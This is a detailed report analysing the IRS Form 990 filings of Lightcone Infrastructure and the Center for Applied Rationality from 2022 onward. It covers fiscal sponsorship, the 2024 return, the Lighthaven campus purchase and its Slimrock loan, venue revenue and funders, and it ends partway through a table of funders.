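# Lightcone Infrastructure's finances in its IRS Form 990 filings, 2022 onward

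## Which organisations file returns for Lightcone, and what the returns can show

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, directed by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence; the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on making AI systems do what people intend; and Lighthaven, a former hotel that it hires out for conferences and training programmes. LessWrong dates from 2009 and was nearly inactive by 2016. Habryka says on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations, that he rebuilt the forum's software in 2017 and recruited a team around it. The team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 and opened a shared office for AI-safety groups in 2021. It announced its present name on 30 September 2021, according to Pablo's entry *Lightcone Infrastructure* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. More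 recently, Lightcone has built websites for other people's projects, such as the AI forecast *AI 2027*, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, its donation page on the giving site Every.org.

Most larger US charities file a public return, Form 990, with the IRS each year, covering their income, spending, assets and governance. Lightcone's finances are hard to follow through these returns because the team is older than the charity that now has its name. For most of the team's existence, its money was in another charity's accounts, and a separate company has ties to the campus.

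### From a CFAR project to a separate charity

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) dates from 2011 and teaches workshops on clear thinking. Lightcone was one of its fiscally sponsored projects. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and spends money for a project that has no active charity of its own. A donor who wanted to support LessWrong in 2022 legally gave to CFAR. CFAR employed the staff and reported the project's income and spending on its own return, combined with those of its other activities.

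CFAR's returns partly separate Lightcone's finances from the rest of the charity's, but only for programme spending. On the 2024 return, which Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces from IRS data, CFAR put $8,664,515 of its $9,710,211 in programme spending, or 89%, under "Research activities (Lightcone project)". The rest went to workshops. The Center for Applied Rationality's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 has a similar split, $8,968,694 against $957,491, and the larger sum is almost certainly Lightcone's. Gifts, cash, debts and overheads appear only as totals for the whole charity. The Lightcone line may also include other projects, since Habryka wrote on Manifund that his team had "provided fiscal sponsorship for a bunch of young projects".

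Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., the newer charity, formed as a California corporation in 2022. Its EIN, the number the IRS uses to identify an organisation, is 92-0861538. Lightcone Foundation of Sparks, Nevada (EIN 92-0636259) is a separate organisation, a grantmaker that supports the Future of Life Foundation. It had $147.7 million in assets in 2022, according to Lucido's *LIGHTCONE FOUNDATION*.

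The corporation was almost inactive until 2024. In its return for that year, available through the nonprofit database Siviq, it reported that its main programme had previously been a fiscally sponsored project under CFAR. In his appeal on Manifund, Habryka described a plan to replace the sponsorship with a new 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible donations. Many of the staff would move with him, and others would work for the new charity on contract from CFAR.

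The move was far from complete by the end of the year. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. reported three employees for 2024, and CFAR reported 24. Habryka stayed on CFAR's payroll, as did Ben Pace and James Babcock, two colleagues whose work he describes in the appeal. CFAR invoiced the new charity for staff time, so adding the two charities' 2024 expenses together could count the same hour of work twice, as a wage at CFAR and as a fee at Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. CFAR also booked $858,700 of "expense reimbursements" as revenue that year, with no breakdown by payer.

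### The company tied to the campus

Lightcone Rose Garden LLC (EIN 88-4056757) is named after the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. It received a grant from Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. in 2024 but has no public return of its own. An LLC with one owner normally counts as part of that owner for tax purposes, so its assets belong on the owner's return. An LLC with several owners usually files as a partnership, and partnership returns are confidential.

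According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, a news story about a lawsuit by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, CFAR owns the LLC, which owns the property. CFAR's returns partly support this. CFAR wrote that it acquired the inn in 2022, and it lists the buildings and a mortgage on its own balance sheet, as the owner of a one-owner LLC would.

CFAR's answers elsewhere on the form do not fit with its owning the LLC. On line 33 of Form 990, a charity reports whether it wholly owns an entity that the tax rules treat as part of it (a "disregarded" entity), and CFAR answered no for 2024. Its copy of the 2022 return has no Schedule R, the attachment on which it would have listed such an entity. The simplest explanation is that CFAR did own the LLC and answered the question wrongly. An outside owner would explain the answer, but not why the buildings are on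 CFAR's balance sheet. The court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as separate defendants, which confirms that they are three legal entities but does not show who owns the LLC.

### What each charity filed, 2022 to 2025

Both charities use the calendar year as their tax year. The table gives revenue and expenses for each charity as a whole, so CFAR's figures include its workshops. The 2022 totals come from CFAR's own copy of its return, and the 2024 totals come from Siviq. For 2023, Cause IQ's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* and Siviq give the same numbers.

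| Tax year | CFAR | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Form 990, amended version dated 28 March 2024: revenue $11,648,954, expenses $10,163,623 | No full return found; short notice (Form 990-N) unconfirmed | Essentially all of it, within CFAR's totals, including the hotel purchase |
| 2023 | Form 990: revenue $9,087,409, expenses $9,407,213 | No full return found; short notice unconfirmed | Essentially all of it, within CFAR's totals |
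| 2024 | Form 990, signed 21 August 2025: revenue $6,329,582, expenses $10,154,994 | Form 990, signed 9 June 2025: revenue $1,577,534, expenses $818,217 | CFAR: the campus, its mortgage and most staff. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc.: gifts made to the new charity and its own spending |
| 2025 | Siviq's series ends with 2024 | None found in a search on 6 December 2026 | None yet |

CFAR said it amended the 2022 return to represent its programmes more accurately, so figures for that year may differ between the original and amended versions.

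The new charity's finances in its first two years are unclear. Siviq holds no return earlier than 2024, and 2024 is also the only year with figures in Lucido's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*. The 2024 return has zeros in every prior-year column and an opening balance of $50 in cash. In Schedule A, where a charity reports up to five years of support, the multi-year total for gifts is $1,572,534, exactly the amount for 2024 alone. According to its own return, then, the corporation raised nothing before 2024.

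A charity that small does not have to file the full form. The IRS lets organisations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less file Form 990-N instead, an electronic notice with a name, an address, a principal officer and a confirmation that receipts are under the limit. Whether Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. filed one for 2022 or 2023 is unconfirmed. The zeros on the later return are consistent with either a notice or no filing. Its continued charitable status doesn't settle the question, because the IRS revokes exemption automatically only after three consecutive years without a required filing, and the 2024 return would have arrived before a third miss. The IRS publishes a searchable list of these notices where this can be checked, but a 990-N contains no accounts, so finding one would add little financial information.

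For tax year 2025 the ordinary deadline was 15 May 2026, and an extension would have moved it to mid-November. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no 2025 return for Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. This is weak evidence that the charity hasn't filed, because returns often take months to reach public databases. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a free archive of returns, is a sensible place to look for it. Federal law also requires charities to let the public inspect their returns, and Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. ticked "upon request" as the way it makes them available. The 2025 return should show how much more of the work had moved to the charity, and whether the campus had moved too.

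### How to read the form

Part I of Form 990 is a one-page summary with this year's figures beside last year's. The detail comes later.

Part VIII lists revenue, starting with gifts and grants, then program service revenue, which is money a charity earns by selling services such as venue hire. Investment income, rent and miscellaneous receipts have their own lines. A charity may report what customers pay to use its building as either program service revenue or rent, so low program service revenue does not by itself mean that a venue earned little.

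Part IX breaks spending down by type of cost in its rows, such as wages, interest or legal fees, and by function in its columns: program services, management and general, or fundraising. Charities decide how to divide spending by function, which involves judgement, so the row totals are better evidence than the column totals. For example, CFAR reported no fundraising expenses for 2024, although it received $3,057,148 in contributions that year and someone presumably spent time asking for them.

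Part X is the balance sheet, with one column for the first day of the year and one for the last. Subtracting liabilities from assets gives net assets, which the form divides into money donors have restricted to a purpose and money the charity can spend freely. Buildings appear at cost less depreciation, which could be much more or much less than they would sell for.

Both charities use accrual accounting, so they record income when it is earned and costs when they are owed, not when cash moves. A grant firmly promised in December and paid in March can count as December's income. A fundraising post that counts cash received may therefore differ from the return for the same year even if both are correct.

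Several schedules carry the details that matter for Lightcone:

- Schedule B lists large contributors.
- Schedule I names US organisations that received grants of more than $5,000. Schedule F covers grants abroad, where the public form can give a region and leave out the recipient.
- Schedule J covers the pay of senior people.
- Schedule O holds written explanations. The statement about Lightcone's past under CFAR comes from there.
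- Schedule R lists related organisations.

On Schedule R, "related" mainly means connected by control, such as one body's power to appoint most of another's board. Sharing premises or staff is not enough. CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. gave the same street address and telephone number for 2024, and the same finance lead, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, signed CFAR's amended 2022 return and the new charity's 2024 return. Both charities reported no related organisations for 2024. That answer can be correct as far as their links to each other go, so the absence of a Schedule R does not show that they are financially separate.

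CFAR reported an independent audit of its 2024 accounts. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. used an outside accounting firm to prepare its return but did not report an audit or an accountant's review.

Databases that republish returns can introduce errors. Lucido lists the new charity's 2024 expenses as $0, but the figure on the return is $818,217. Siviq's governance checklist shows "No" for audited statements at CFAR, although the data fields further down the same page record the audit. The fields of the return are more reliable than a summary when the two disagree.

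### Why the donors' names are missing

A charity that must complete Schedule B gives the IRS the name, address and contribution amount of each large contributor, in most cases those who gave $5,000 or more in the year. Federal law protects the privacy of donors to public charities, so the IRS removes their names and addresses before it releases the return. In Siviq's copy of the Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. return, every donor field, including the amount, reads "RESTRICTED". The return shows that the charity received $1,572,534 in contributions in 2024, but not how that total was divided among donors.

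Some gifts appear on the giver's own public return. Private foundations must list the grants they make on Form 990-PF, and public charities name their larger US grantees on Schedule I. Neither shows gifts that individuals make directly. When a gift comes through a donor-advised fund, an account at one charity from which a donor recommends grants to others, the return names only the charity that holds the account. A grant meant for Lightcone before 2024 would normally be listed with CFAR as the recipient.

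Identifying the funders therefore depends on grantmakers' announcements, Habryka's fundraising posts and court records. The FTX lawsuit, for example, made public the dates and amounts of a series of 2022 payments to CFAR, as Protos reported. The public copy of CFAR's return for that year gives only a total for contributions.

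## The 2024 return, line by line

Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. took in $1,577,534 in 2024 and spent $818,217. Its net assets rose from $50 to $759,367 over the year. These figures come from the return its finance lead signed on 9 June 2025, which Siviq reproduces field by field. They cover only a small part of Lightcone's work, because the new charity spent $714,105 on programmes while CFAR spent about twelve times as much on the Lightcone project that year.

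No earlier full return has turned up, but two entries on the 2024 return are weak evidence that one exists. The charity answered yes when asked whether it had started programmes that it hadn't described on a previous return, and it entered zeros in the column for the previous year. The IRS tells first-time filers to answer no and leave that column blank, but a preparer could easily get both wrong.

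### Income and reserves

Nearly all the revenue, $1,572,534, came from gifts. These included two gifts of publicly traded shares, which the charity recorded at their sale value of $190,217. The remaining $5,000 of revenue came from program services, which the charity labeled "corporate metastrategy" without naming a customer or describing them further.

The charity had 48% of its revenue left after expenses. On 31 December it had $648,048 in cash and $144,403 in accounts receivable, and it owed $33,084 in unpaid bills. Accounts receivable normally means unpaid invoices, and Form 990 has a separate line for promised gifts. But the charity had only $5,000 in sales, so its customers can't have owed it $144,403. Most of the receivable was probably donations that had not yet arrived, though a refund due from CFAR would look the same on the balance sheet.

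Net assets of $759,367 would have covered about eleven months of the charity's own spending at the 2024 rate. But CFAR was still paying for most of Lightcone, and at the rate CFAR was spending on the Lightcone project, the same money would have lasted about a month.

### Where the money went

| Expense | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research consulting | $220,439 | 27% |
| Grant to an organisation in Europe | $170,000 | 21% |
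| Grant to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC | $158,765 | 19% |
| Wages | $122,769 | 15% |
| Management fees | $65,825 | 8% |
| Information technology | $44,266 | 5% |
| Office expenses | $11,699 | 1% |
| Payroll taxes | $10,127 | 1% |
| Legal fees | $6,323 | 1% |
| Processing fees and similar costs | $5,414 | 1% |
| Employee benefits | $1,730 | under 1% |
| Advertising | $589 | under 1% |
| Insurance | $271 | under 1% |
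| **Total** | **$818,217** | |

About three-quarters of the spending went to outside people and organisations as fees or grants, which is consistent with the charity's reliance on CFAR's staff. The consulting and management fees presumably include CFAR's invoices for staff time, but the return does not identify them.

Lightcone reported paying no contractor more than $100,000 during the year. If that is right, the research consulting money went to more than one payee, and CFAR received at most $100,000 for its services, plus any share of the $33,084 in unpaid bills that was owed to it. Some staff hours may therefore be counted at both charities, but the overlap would be small, at most about $133,000 against CFAR's expenses of more than $10 million.

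The European grant went by wire transfer to a single unnamed organisation for "conducting research". The charity may have been passing on money raised for a separate project, though nothing on the 2024 return ties the grant to a particular gift. It has since done this for a project called AI Lab Watch. The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, includes $371,000 for that project in 2025, with Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. as the receiving charity.

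The charity reported 87% of its spending as programme expenses, 12% as management and 0.4% as fundraising. The fundraising figure, $3,525, consists of advertising and processing fees, with no wages.

### The grant for a FlexHEG workshop

At the end of the year, $54,060 of the charity's net assets were restricted by a donor. That matches the amount of a grant to organise a two-day workshop on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG).

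FlexHEG is a proposal to build compliance checks into the hardware that runs advanced AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, discuss possible modifications to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. If several countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, a chip's owner could use the built-in checks to show that it was keeping to the limit without revealing its models or data, so the countries would not have to rely on each other's word.

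The charity planned the workshop for early 2025 at FAR Labs, another venue in Berkeley. It expected about 30 people, including "eight funded R & D teams". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists eight grantees, very probably the same teams, in a round worth about $4.1 million. It lists no grant to Lightcone, so the source of the $54,060 is still unknown.

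The restricted balance equals the full grant, so the charity had charged nothing to the grant by 31 December. Yet the return describes work already under way, including an agenda, terms for sharing intellectual property and preliminary design studies. The charity assigned all $714,105 of its programme spending to its main research programme, so the preparation either cost it nothing or is included in that figure.

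### No campus in the accounts

Nothing in the 2024 return shows that Lightcone runs a venue, Lighthaven. The balance sheet lists no land, buildings, equipment or mortgage. The return lists no expenses for rent, interest or depreciation, and no rental income. The programme description covers LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and "intensive workshops" but does not mention Lighthaven.

The charity reported no related organisations and answered no when asked whether it owned a disregarded entity. That answer is consistent with its listing the payment to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as a grant on Schedule I. If the charity had wholly owned the LLC, the payment would have been an internal transfer and would not belong there. If CFAR owns the LLC, as Protos reported, the $158,765 was a grant to CFAR for tax purposes.

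### Board and oversight

Habryka was the only voting member of the board in 2024, and the charity counted no independent directors. Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo joined in January 2025. Gray had been one of the four people who recommended grants in SFF's FlexHEG round. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, the forecast whose website Lightcone built. The charity describes both as independent, which on Form 990 mainly means that a director receives no pay from the charity and does no substantial business with it.

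The charity also reported that it had members with the power to choose directors. In nonprofit law, such members have voting rights over the corporation, a little like shareholders. The charity explained that Habryka had selected and approved the new trustees. It is unclear from the return whether he kept that power afterwards. If he did, he could replace directors who disagreed with him, and a three-person board would be a weaker check than it appears.

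In 2024, Habryka was the charity's sole director, so no other director could review its payments to his own employer, CFAR, for staff time or its grant to a company tied to the campus he ran. The charity's bylaws included a conflict-of-interest policy, but the charity wrote that this policy "mostly did not apply" that year because CFAR employed most of the staff and CFAR's policies covered them. The charity had a whistleblower policy but no document retention policy.

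Gray and Kokotajlo could review the return by email before the charity filed it. The charity had no outside audit, which is ordinary for its size, since California requires one only when annual revenue reaches $2 million.

### Habryka's $3,000

The return lists Habryka as executive director, working an average of 12 hours a week for total pay of $3,000. He was still on CFAR's payroll and, according to a note on Schedule J, went without salary for most of 2024. After he began drawing pay again in December, CFAR invoiced Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. for $3,000 of his wages. The note does not include his total wages.

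Siviq, a database that compares executive pay, ranks Lightcone's top pay above that of 40% of similar nonprofits, but the $3,000 is only Lightcone's share of a wage that another charity paid. Lightcone also ticked yes to having a process for reviewing its director's pay, then explained that the requirement did not apply in 2024 because he worked for a different organisation.

### The $158,765 from "disqualified persons"

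On Schedule A, a charity shows that it has enough public support to count as a public charity and avoid the stricter rules for private foundations. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. used the test in section 509(a)(2) of the tax code. To pass it, under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity must normally get more than a third of its support from gifts, grants and the sale of services related to its mission, and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business.

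Money from "disqualified persons", meaning insiders and large donors, does not count towards the first third. The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* lists a charity's directors and officers, its substantial contributors, their close relatives, and companies in which these people hold more than 35% of the votes. A substantial contributor has given more than $5,000 and more than 2% of all the contributions the charity has received. For Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. in 2024, 2% was $31,451.

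The charity reported $158,765 received from disqualified persons. Subtracting this from total support gives exactly the public support on the form:

$1,577,534 − $158,765 = $1,418,769

However, $158,765 is also the exact amount of the grant the charity paid to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and this line is for money received, not grants paid.

Most likely, someone regarded the LLC as a disqualified person and entered the grant on the wrong kind of line by mistake. The form appears to contain at least one other mistake. The charity answered no when asked whether it had more than $10,000 in income or spending from activities abroad, including grantmaking, but it reported the $170,000 European grant a few lines later. However, the charity also said that it had made no grant to an insider, a large donor or a company they control. That doesn't fit the explanation for the LLC entry, because a preparer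 who thought the LLC was disqualified should have answered yes.

If the entry is a mistake, the correct figure is probably not zero. The two gifts of shares totaled $190,217, so at least one was worth more than $95,000, about three times the 2% threshold. Anyone who gave that much directly would be a disqualified person.

The entry could also be correct. A large donor might have given $158,765 for the campus, and the charity might have passed on the whole sum, which would explain why the two figures match. The remaining $1.41 million in gifts would then have to come from people who gave no more than $31,451 each, or from other public charities, whose gifts count as public support. That is possible, because those include charities that hold donor-advised funds, which donors who follow SFF's recommendations usually use.

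It is much less likely that the LLC itself gave the charity $158,765 and received the same amount back. Nothing else on the return suggests such an exchange. If CFAR owns the LLC, the money would count as a gift from CFAR, a public charity, so it would not belong on the line.

The return does not show which explanation is right, but the answer does not affect the charity's status for 2024. Even without the $158,765, public support was 90% of the total, far above the required third. The charity also ticked the box for organisations in their first five years, which do not have to calculate the percentage on the form. The IRS tells charities to keep a list of the disqualified persons whose gifts are counted in this entry, with the amount each one gave, and not to file it with the return. If the entry is correct, the donor's name should be in Lightcone Infrastructure Inc.'s records.

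## Lighthaven: the purchase, the loan and the venue's income

The Lighthaven campus appears on CFAR's 2024 return, not on Lightcone Infrastructure Inc.'s. At the end of that year, according to Siviq, CFAR had $22.0 million in land, buildings and equipment and owed $20.8 million in debt secured on property. During the year it received $2.2 million in rent, nearly three-quarters as much as it received in gifts, and had $1.1 million in interest expense. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, who also donates to Lightcone, lent the money for the campus.

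### The purchase

Before Lighthaven, Lightcone ran a rented office in downtown Berkeley. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, Habryka says the hotel that became Lighthaven cost $16.5 million and its renovation about $6 million. Critics of Lightcone have quoted, on discussion forums, parts of the complaint that the FTX estate filed in its bankruptcy case (22-11068). According to those passages, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC completed the purchase on or about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd. lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation. The Guardian, as quoted in the same discussions, identified Slimrock as Tallinn's Singapore company and reported that $16.5 million of the loan was for the hotel and $3.5 million for repairs.

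Habryka gave a consistent account in a comment under the 2024 post, where he wrote that about $3.5 million of the renovation money came from "the mortgage from Jaan Tallinn". The loan therefore covered the whole purchase price.

In that comment Habryka put the renovation total higher, at $7 million to $8 million, but he included $1.2 million that Lightcone spent on a neighbouring property. Without that property, the total is close to the $6 million in the post. About $3 million came from grants through SFF and Open Philanthropy. Water and mould damage had pushed the cost to around the 85th percentile of his estimates.

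FTX also sent a $1 million deposit for the hotel. According to Protos, court filings describe the deposit as an unrepaid loan. Habryka wrote that FTX "never gave us money directly for Lighthaven", and that FTX later recovered the $1 million from the title company, the firm that handles the money in a property sale. Both accounts can be true if the deposit stayed with the title company and Slimrock's loan paid for the hotel.

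### The campus in CFAR's returns

The returns of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) include the campus and its debt in all three years, as forum commenters have said. The 2022 figures below come from CFAR's own copy of its return, and the later ones come from Siviq.

| CFAR | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and equipment, after depreciation | $21,392,436 | $22,817,348 | $22,026,042 |
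| Debt secured on property | under $21.4 million | $21,870,032 | $20,848,988 |
| All liabilities | $21,363,207 | $23,597,246 | $22,460,859 |
| Rent received | $423,672 | at most $587,982 | $2,224,970 |

CFAR's liabilities were $1.2 million at the start of 2022, so the increase that year is about the size of the Slimrock loan. Most of the 2022 rent probably came from somewhere other than the hotel, since CFAR had the hotel for only the last eight weeks of the year. The 2023 figure is an upper limit because it includes other miscellaneous income.

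At the end of 2024, CFAR held property that had cost it $24.1 million before depreciation. Habryka's figures for the hotel, the renovation and the neighbouring property add up to between $23.5 million and $24.5 million, so CFAR's total probably includes the neighbouring property. He had said that "we" own that property in full and that it was worth about $1 million, and he had tried to borrow against it.

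CFAR recorded $270,564 of the cost as land, which is very little for a hotel site in Berkeley. Land is not depreciated, so this split makes CFAR's yearly depreciation larger and the property's book value fall faster than a more even split would.

### The loan

Slimrock's security is a deed of trust and an assignment of rents. A deed of trust, California's usual form of mortgage, allows a trustee to sell the property if the borrower defaults and repay the lender from the proceeds. An assignment of rents gives the lender a claim on the property's rental income. The forum question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* also cites county records that link Slimrock to the purchase through an assignment of rents.

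Habryka gives the interest as $1 million a year, or 5% on $20 million. CFAR reported interest expense of $1,082,308 for 2024, which is 5.1% of the average of its opening and closing secured debt. Repaying principal reduces a debt and is not an expense, so CFAR's accounts contradict one forum critic's argument that the $1 million is an instalment on an interest-free loan.

The rate was low for the time. The US prime rate, a benchmark for business lending, rose to 7% in the week of the purchase. Lightcone might also have struggled to get a bank loan. Habryka wrote that when he looked for a loan on the neighbouring building, banks saw Lightcone as a "non-standard corporate entity".

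Interest was due each November. In 2024 Lightcone negotiated a delay until March 2025. Habryka said at the time that it had about $200,000 in the bank. The delay left two payments due in 2025, which made up $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone then expected to spend over the next year. Habryka told a commenter that missing them would mean "something close to bankruptcy". According to its fundraising post from the end of 2025, Lightcone made the delayed payment that year out of donations.

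The delay should not affect the interest expense on CFAR's 2024 return, because CFAR uses accrual accounting. The $1,021,044 fall in its secured debt during 2024 is harder to explain, because Lightcone had postponed that year's payment and nobody has described it as paying off principal. The fall is about the size of one year's interest, so the opening balance may have included unpaid interest from 2023 that CFAR then paid. CFAR may instead have repaid a second, smaller loan. The postponed interest could be part of the $1.5 million CFAR listed as unpaid bills and accrued expenses.

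CFAR reported the debt on the line for unrelated lenders and answered no when asked whether it owed money to an insider, a substantial contributor or a company that such a person controls. That answer was wrong if Tallinn counted as a substantial contributor to CFAR, and CFAR should then have described the loan on Schedule L, the attachment for dealings with insiders. But if he gave only through a donor-advised fund, the answer could have been correct.

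### Who owns the campus

There are at least three accounts of who owns Lighthaven:

- CFAR is the owner according to its own returns and to Protos, which reported that it holds the campus through Lightcone Rose Garden LLC.
- Habryka, as quoted by a forum critic, said that a company owned by Tallinn has "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", though he added that the details were messy.
- A LessWrong post from June 2026, quoted in the same discussion, names the owner as "Lighthaven LLC" and says that this company belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure.

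Habryka's remark makes most sense as a description of the lender's claim. In property, "equity" often means what the owner would keep after selling the property and repaying the debt. In late 2024 he valued the campus at about $20 million, the size of the mortgage, and thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million. At either price, Slimrock would take all the proceeds. He was reportedly answering a question about whether the campus was at risk, and on this reading he meant that other creditors would gain little by seizing it. If Slimrock literally owned the LLC, CFAR would have had no reason to list $22 million in buildings.

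If Lightcone stopped paying, Slimrock would not automatically own Lighthaven, contrary to what some critics say. The trustee would hold a sale, and Slimrock could bid the debt it was owed in place of cash. If the campus sold for more than the debt, the surplus would go to any other creditors with claims on the property and then to the owner.

The June 2026 account and CFAR's returns could both be correct if CFAR transferred the LLC after 2024, which would fit with the rest of Lightcone's move out of CFAR. By late 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure presented its finances in two parts, "Lighthaven LLC" and "Lightcone Nonprofit". It is unclear whether Lighthaven LLC is a new name for Lightcone Rose Garden LLC or a different company. If the transfer happened in 2025, the new charity's return for that year should include the buildings and the loan, and its assets would rise from under $1 million to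 more than $20 million.

The $158,765 grant that Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. made to the LLC in 2024 most likely went toward the campus's running costs. The only purpose listed on the return, as Siviq reproduces it, is "charitable program activities". By Habryka's figures, the grant would have covered about a fifth of Lighthaven's $800,000 shortfall that year. If CFAR owned the LLC, the money should also appear in CFAR's income, perhaps among its contributions or expense reimbursements.

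### What the venue earns

Lightcone offered the finished seven-building campus at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects it considered good for the world, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*. For organisations it already knew, Lightcone set the price halfway between the most the customer said it would pay and Lightcone's estimate of its own cost to host the event.

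On average, customers valued an event at about twice what it cost Lightcone to host, so they paid about one and a half times the cost. Charging their full stated maximum would have raised a third more. Their true maximum may have been higher, since a customer who knew the formula could get a lower price by understating it. By late 2024 Habryka had moved towards ordinary negotiation and expected to raise prices.

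The table gives his figures for the venue. The 2024 figures and the 2025 forecast come from the 2024 post, and the 2025 result comes from the post a year later. The later post gives total costs of $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest, which the table lists separately.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
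| Upkeep, staff and taxes | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | none | $0.4 million |

Revenue and costs exceeded the forecast in both years. Habryka had expected upkeep to stay flat in 2025 because he saw inefficiencies to remove and some one-off costs. Instead it rose by about $1 million, more than offsetting the extra $600,000 in revenue. The shortfall may have been slightly larger than the post suggests, since Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* puts the previous year's support for Lighthaven at around $500,000.

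The June 2026 LessWrong post, as quoted, gives more favourable figures for 2025: revenue of $3.25 million and an operating profit of about $850,000, which would fall only $150,000 short of covering interest. A commenter attributed the difference to some $250,000 in property tax that Lightcone hoped to avoid through an exemption. The amount is plausible, since CFAR reported $336,475 in taxes for 2024, separately from payroll taxes. The post projects revenue of $3.5 million for 2026 but reports sparse bookings for the autumn.

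These figures do not appear to include all the staff time that the venue uses. Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for its core staff, and Habryka guessed that about 65% of their time would go to LessWrong. One commenter assigned the other 35%, or $490,000, to Lighthaven, which is probably too much because the staff also work on other projects. Still, the venue can break even in Habryka's table and depend partly on donors to pay its staff.

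Only the 2024 results can be checked against a return so far. CFAR's rental income for that year, $2,224,970, is about $425,000 more than Habryka's revenue figure. He published that figure before the year ended, so it may have left out some late bookings. Accrual accounting could explain more of the gap. CFAR's deferred revenue, money received for services it had not yet provided, fell by $161,250 during the year. If that money was mostly deposits paid in 2023 for events in 2024, CFAR would have counted it as 2024 income. Some of the rental income could also have come from property other than Lighthaven.

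The costs are harder to check because CFAR did not report the campus separately. Its return includes $410,157 for occupancy, $336,475 in taxes and $312,536 paid to a cleaning company. Together these come to just under $1.1 million. Adding venue staff and repairs could easily bring the total to Habryka's $1.6 million.

Habryka left out depreciation, which was $933,559 for CFAR in 2024, nearly all of it on buildings. The campus lost about $1.4 million that year, calculated from CFAR's rent and interest, Habryka's upkeep figure and this depreciation. His $800,000 figure is more useful to a donor who wants to know how much cash Lighthaven needs, but the larger loss matters over decades, as roofs and plumbing wear out.

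CFAR classed all of the rent as income from its charitable purpose and reported no unrelated business income. The classification is easy to defend for rent from AI-safety conferences and research fellowships, but less obviously right for rent from outside customers, since Lightcone's opening announcement said it would rent to "a wide variety of people/projects" to cover its operating costs.

### Donations and the interest bill

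Critics object that people who give to Lightcone are helping to pay interest to Slimrock, a company owned by one of Lightcone's largest donors. This was true in 2025. The venue's revenue exceeded its costs other than interest by about $600,000, while the two interest payments came to $2 million. Donations therefore covered about $1.4 million of the interest, out of roughly $3.1 million that Lightcone spent from donations that year. The amount should be much smaller in 2026, without a second, postponed payment.

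Tallinn does not necessarily profit from the arrangement overall. His company lent the full price of the hotel at a below-market rate and agreed to wait for a payment. A commercial lender would probably have asked for a large deposit and a higher rate. But donors would not have learned who received the interest from the 2024 post itself, which refers only to "our Lighthaven mortgage". Habryka named Tallinn as the lender in the comments.

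In 2024, Habryka responded to a related complaint, that Lighthaven is a financial burden on LessWrong. He said that the venue would come within about $100,000 of breaking even, apart from the postponed interest, and that most of the money Lightcone needed was for LessWrong and its other work. He also argued that the old office had cost about $1 million a year for much less space. Lighthaven's 2025 shortfall was four times his estimate, but still well below the $1.7 million that Lightcone's other projects used.

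I found no reply from Habryka to the specific objection about Tallinn's two roles. Tallinn did not respond when the Guardian asked him about the loan, according to passages that critics quote from its report.

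## Who paid for Lightcone, and how the fundraiser posts compare with the returns

Lightcone's largest disclosed funder since 2022 is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* covers two grants from September 2022, totalling $4.5 million over two years. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a further $2.96 million, also over two years. Good Ventures' record, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, dates that award to October 2023.

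The next funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names CFAR as the charity receiving Lightcone's money, while its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. The largest individual donors Habryka named in Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 post are Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded Ripple and Stellar.

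| Date | Funder | Amount | Receiving charity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $3.4 million (inferred) | CFAR | Lightcone; about half later repaid |
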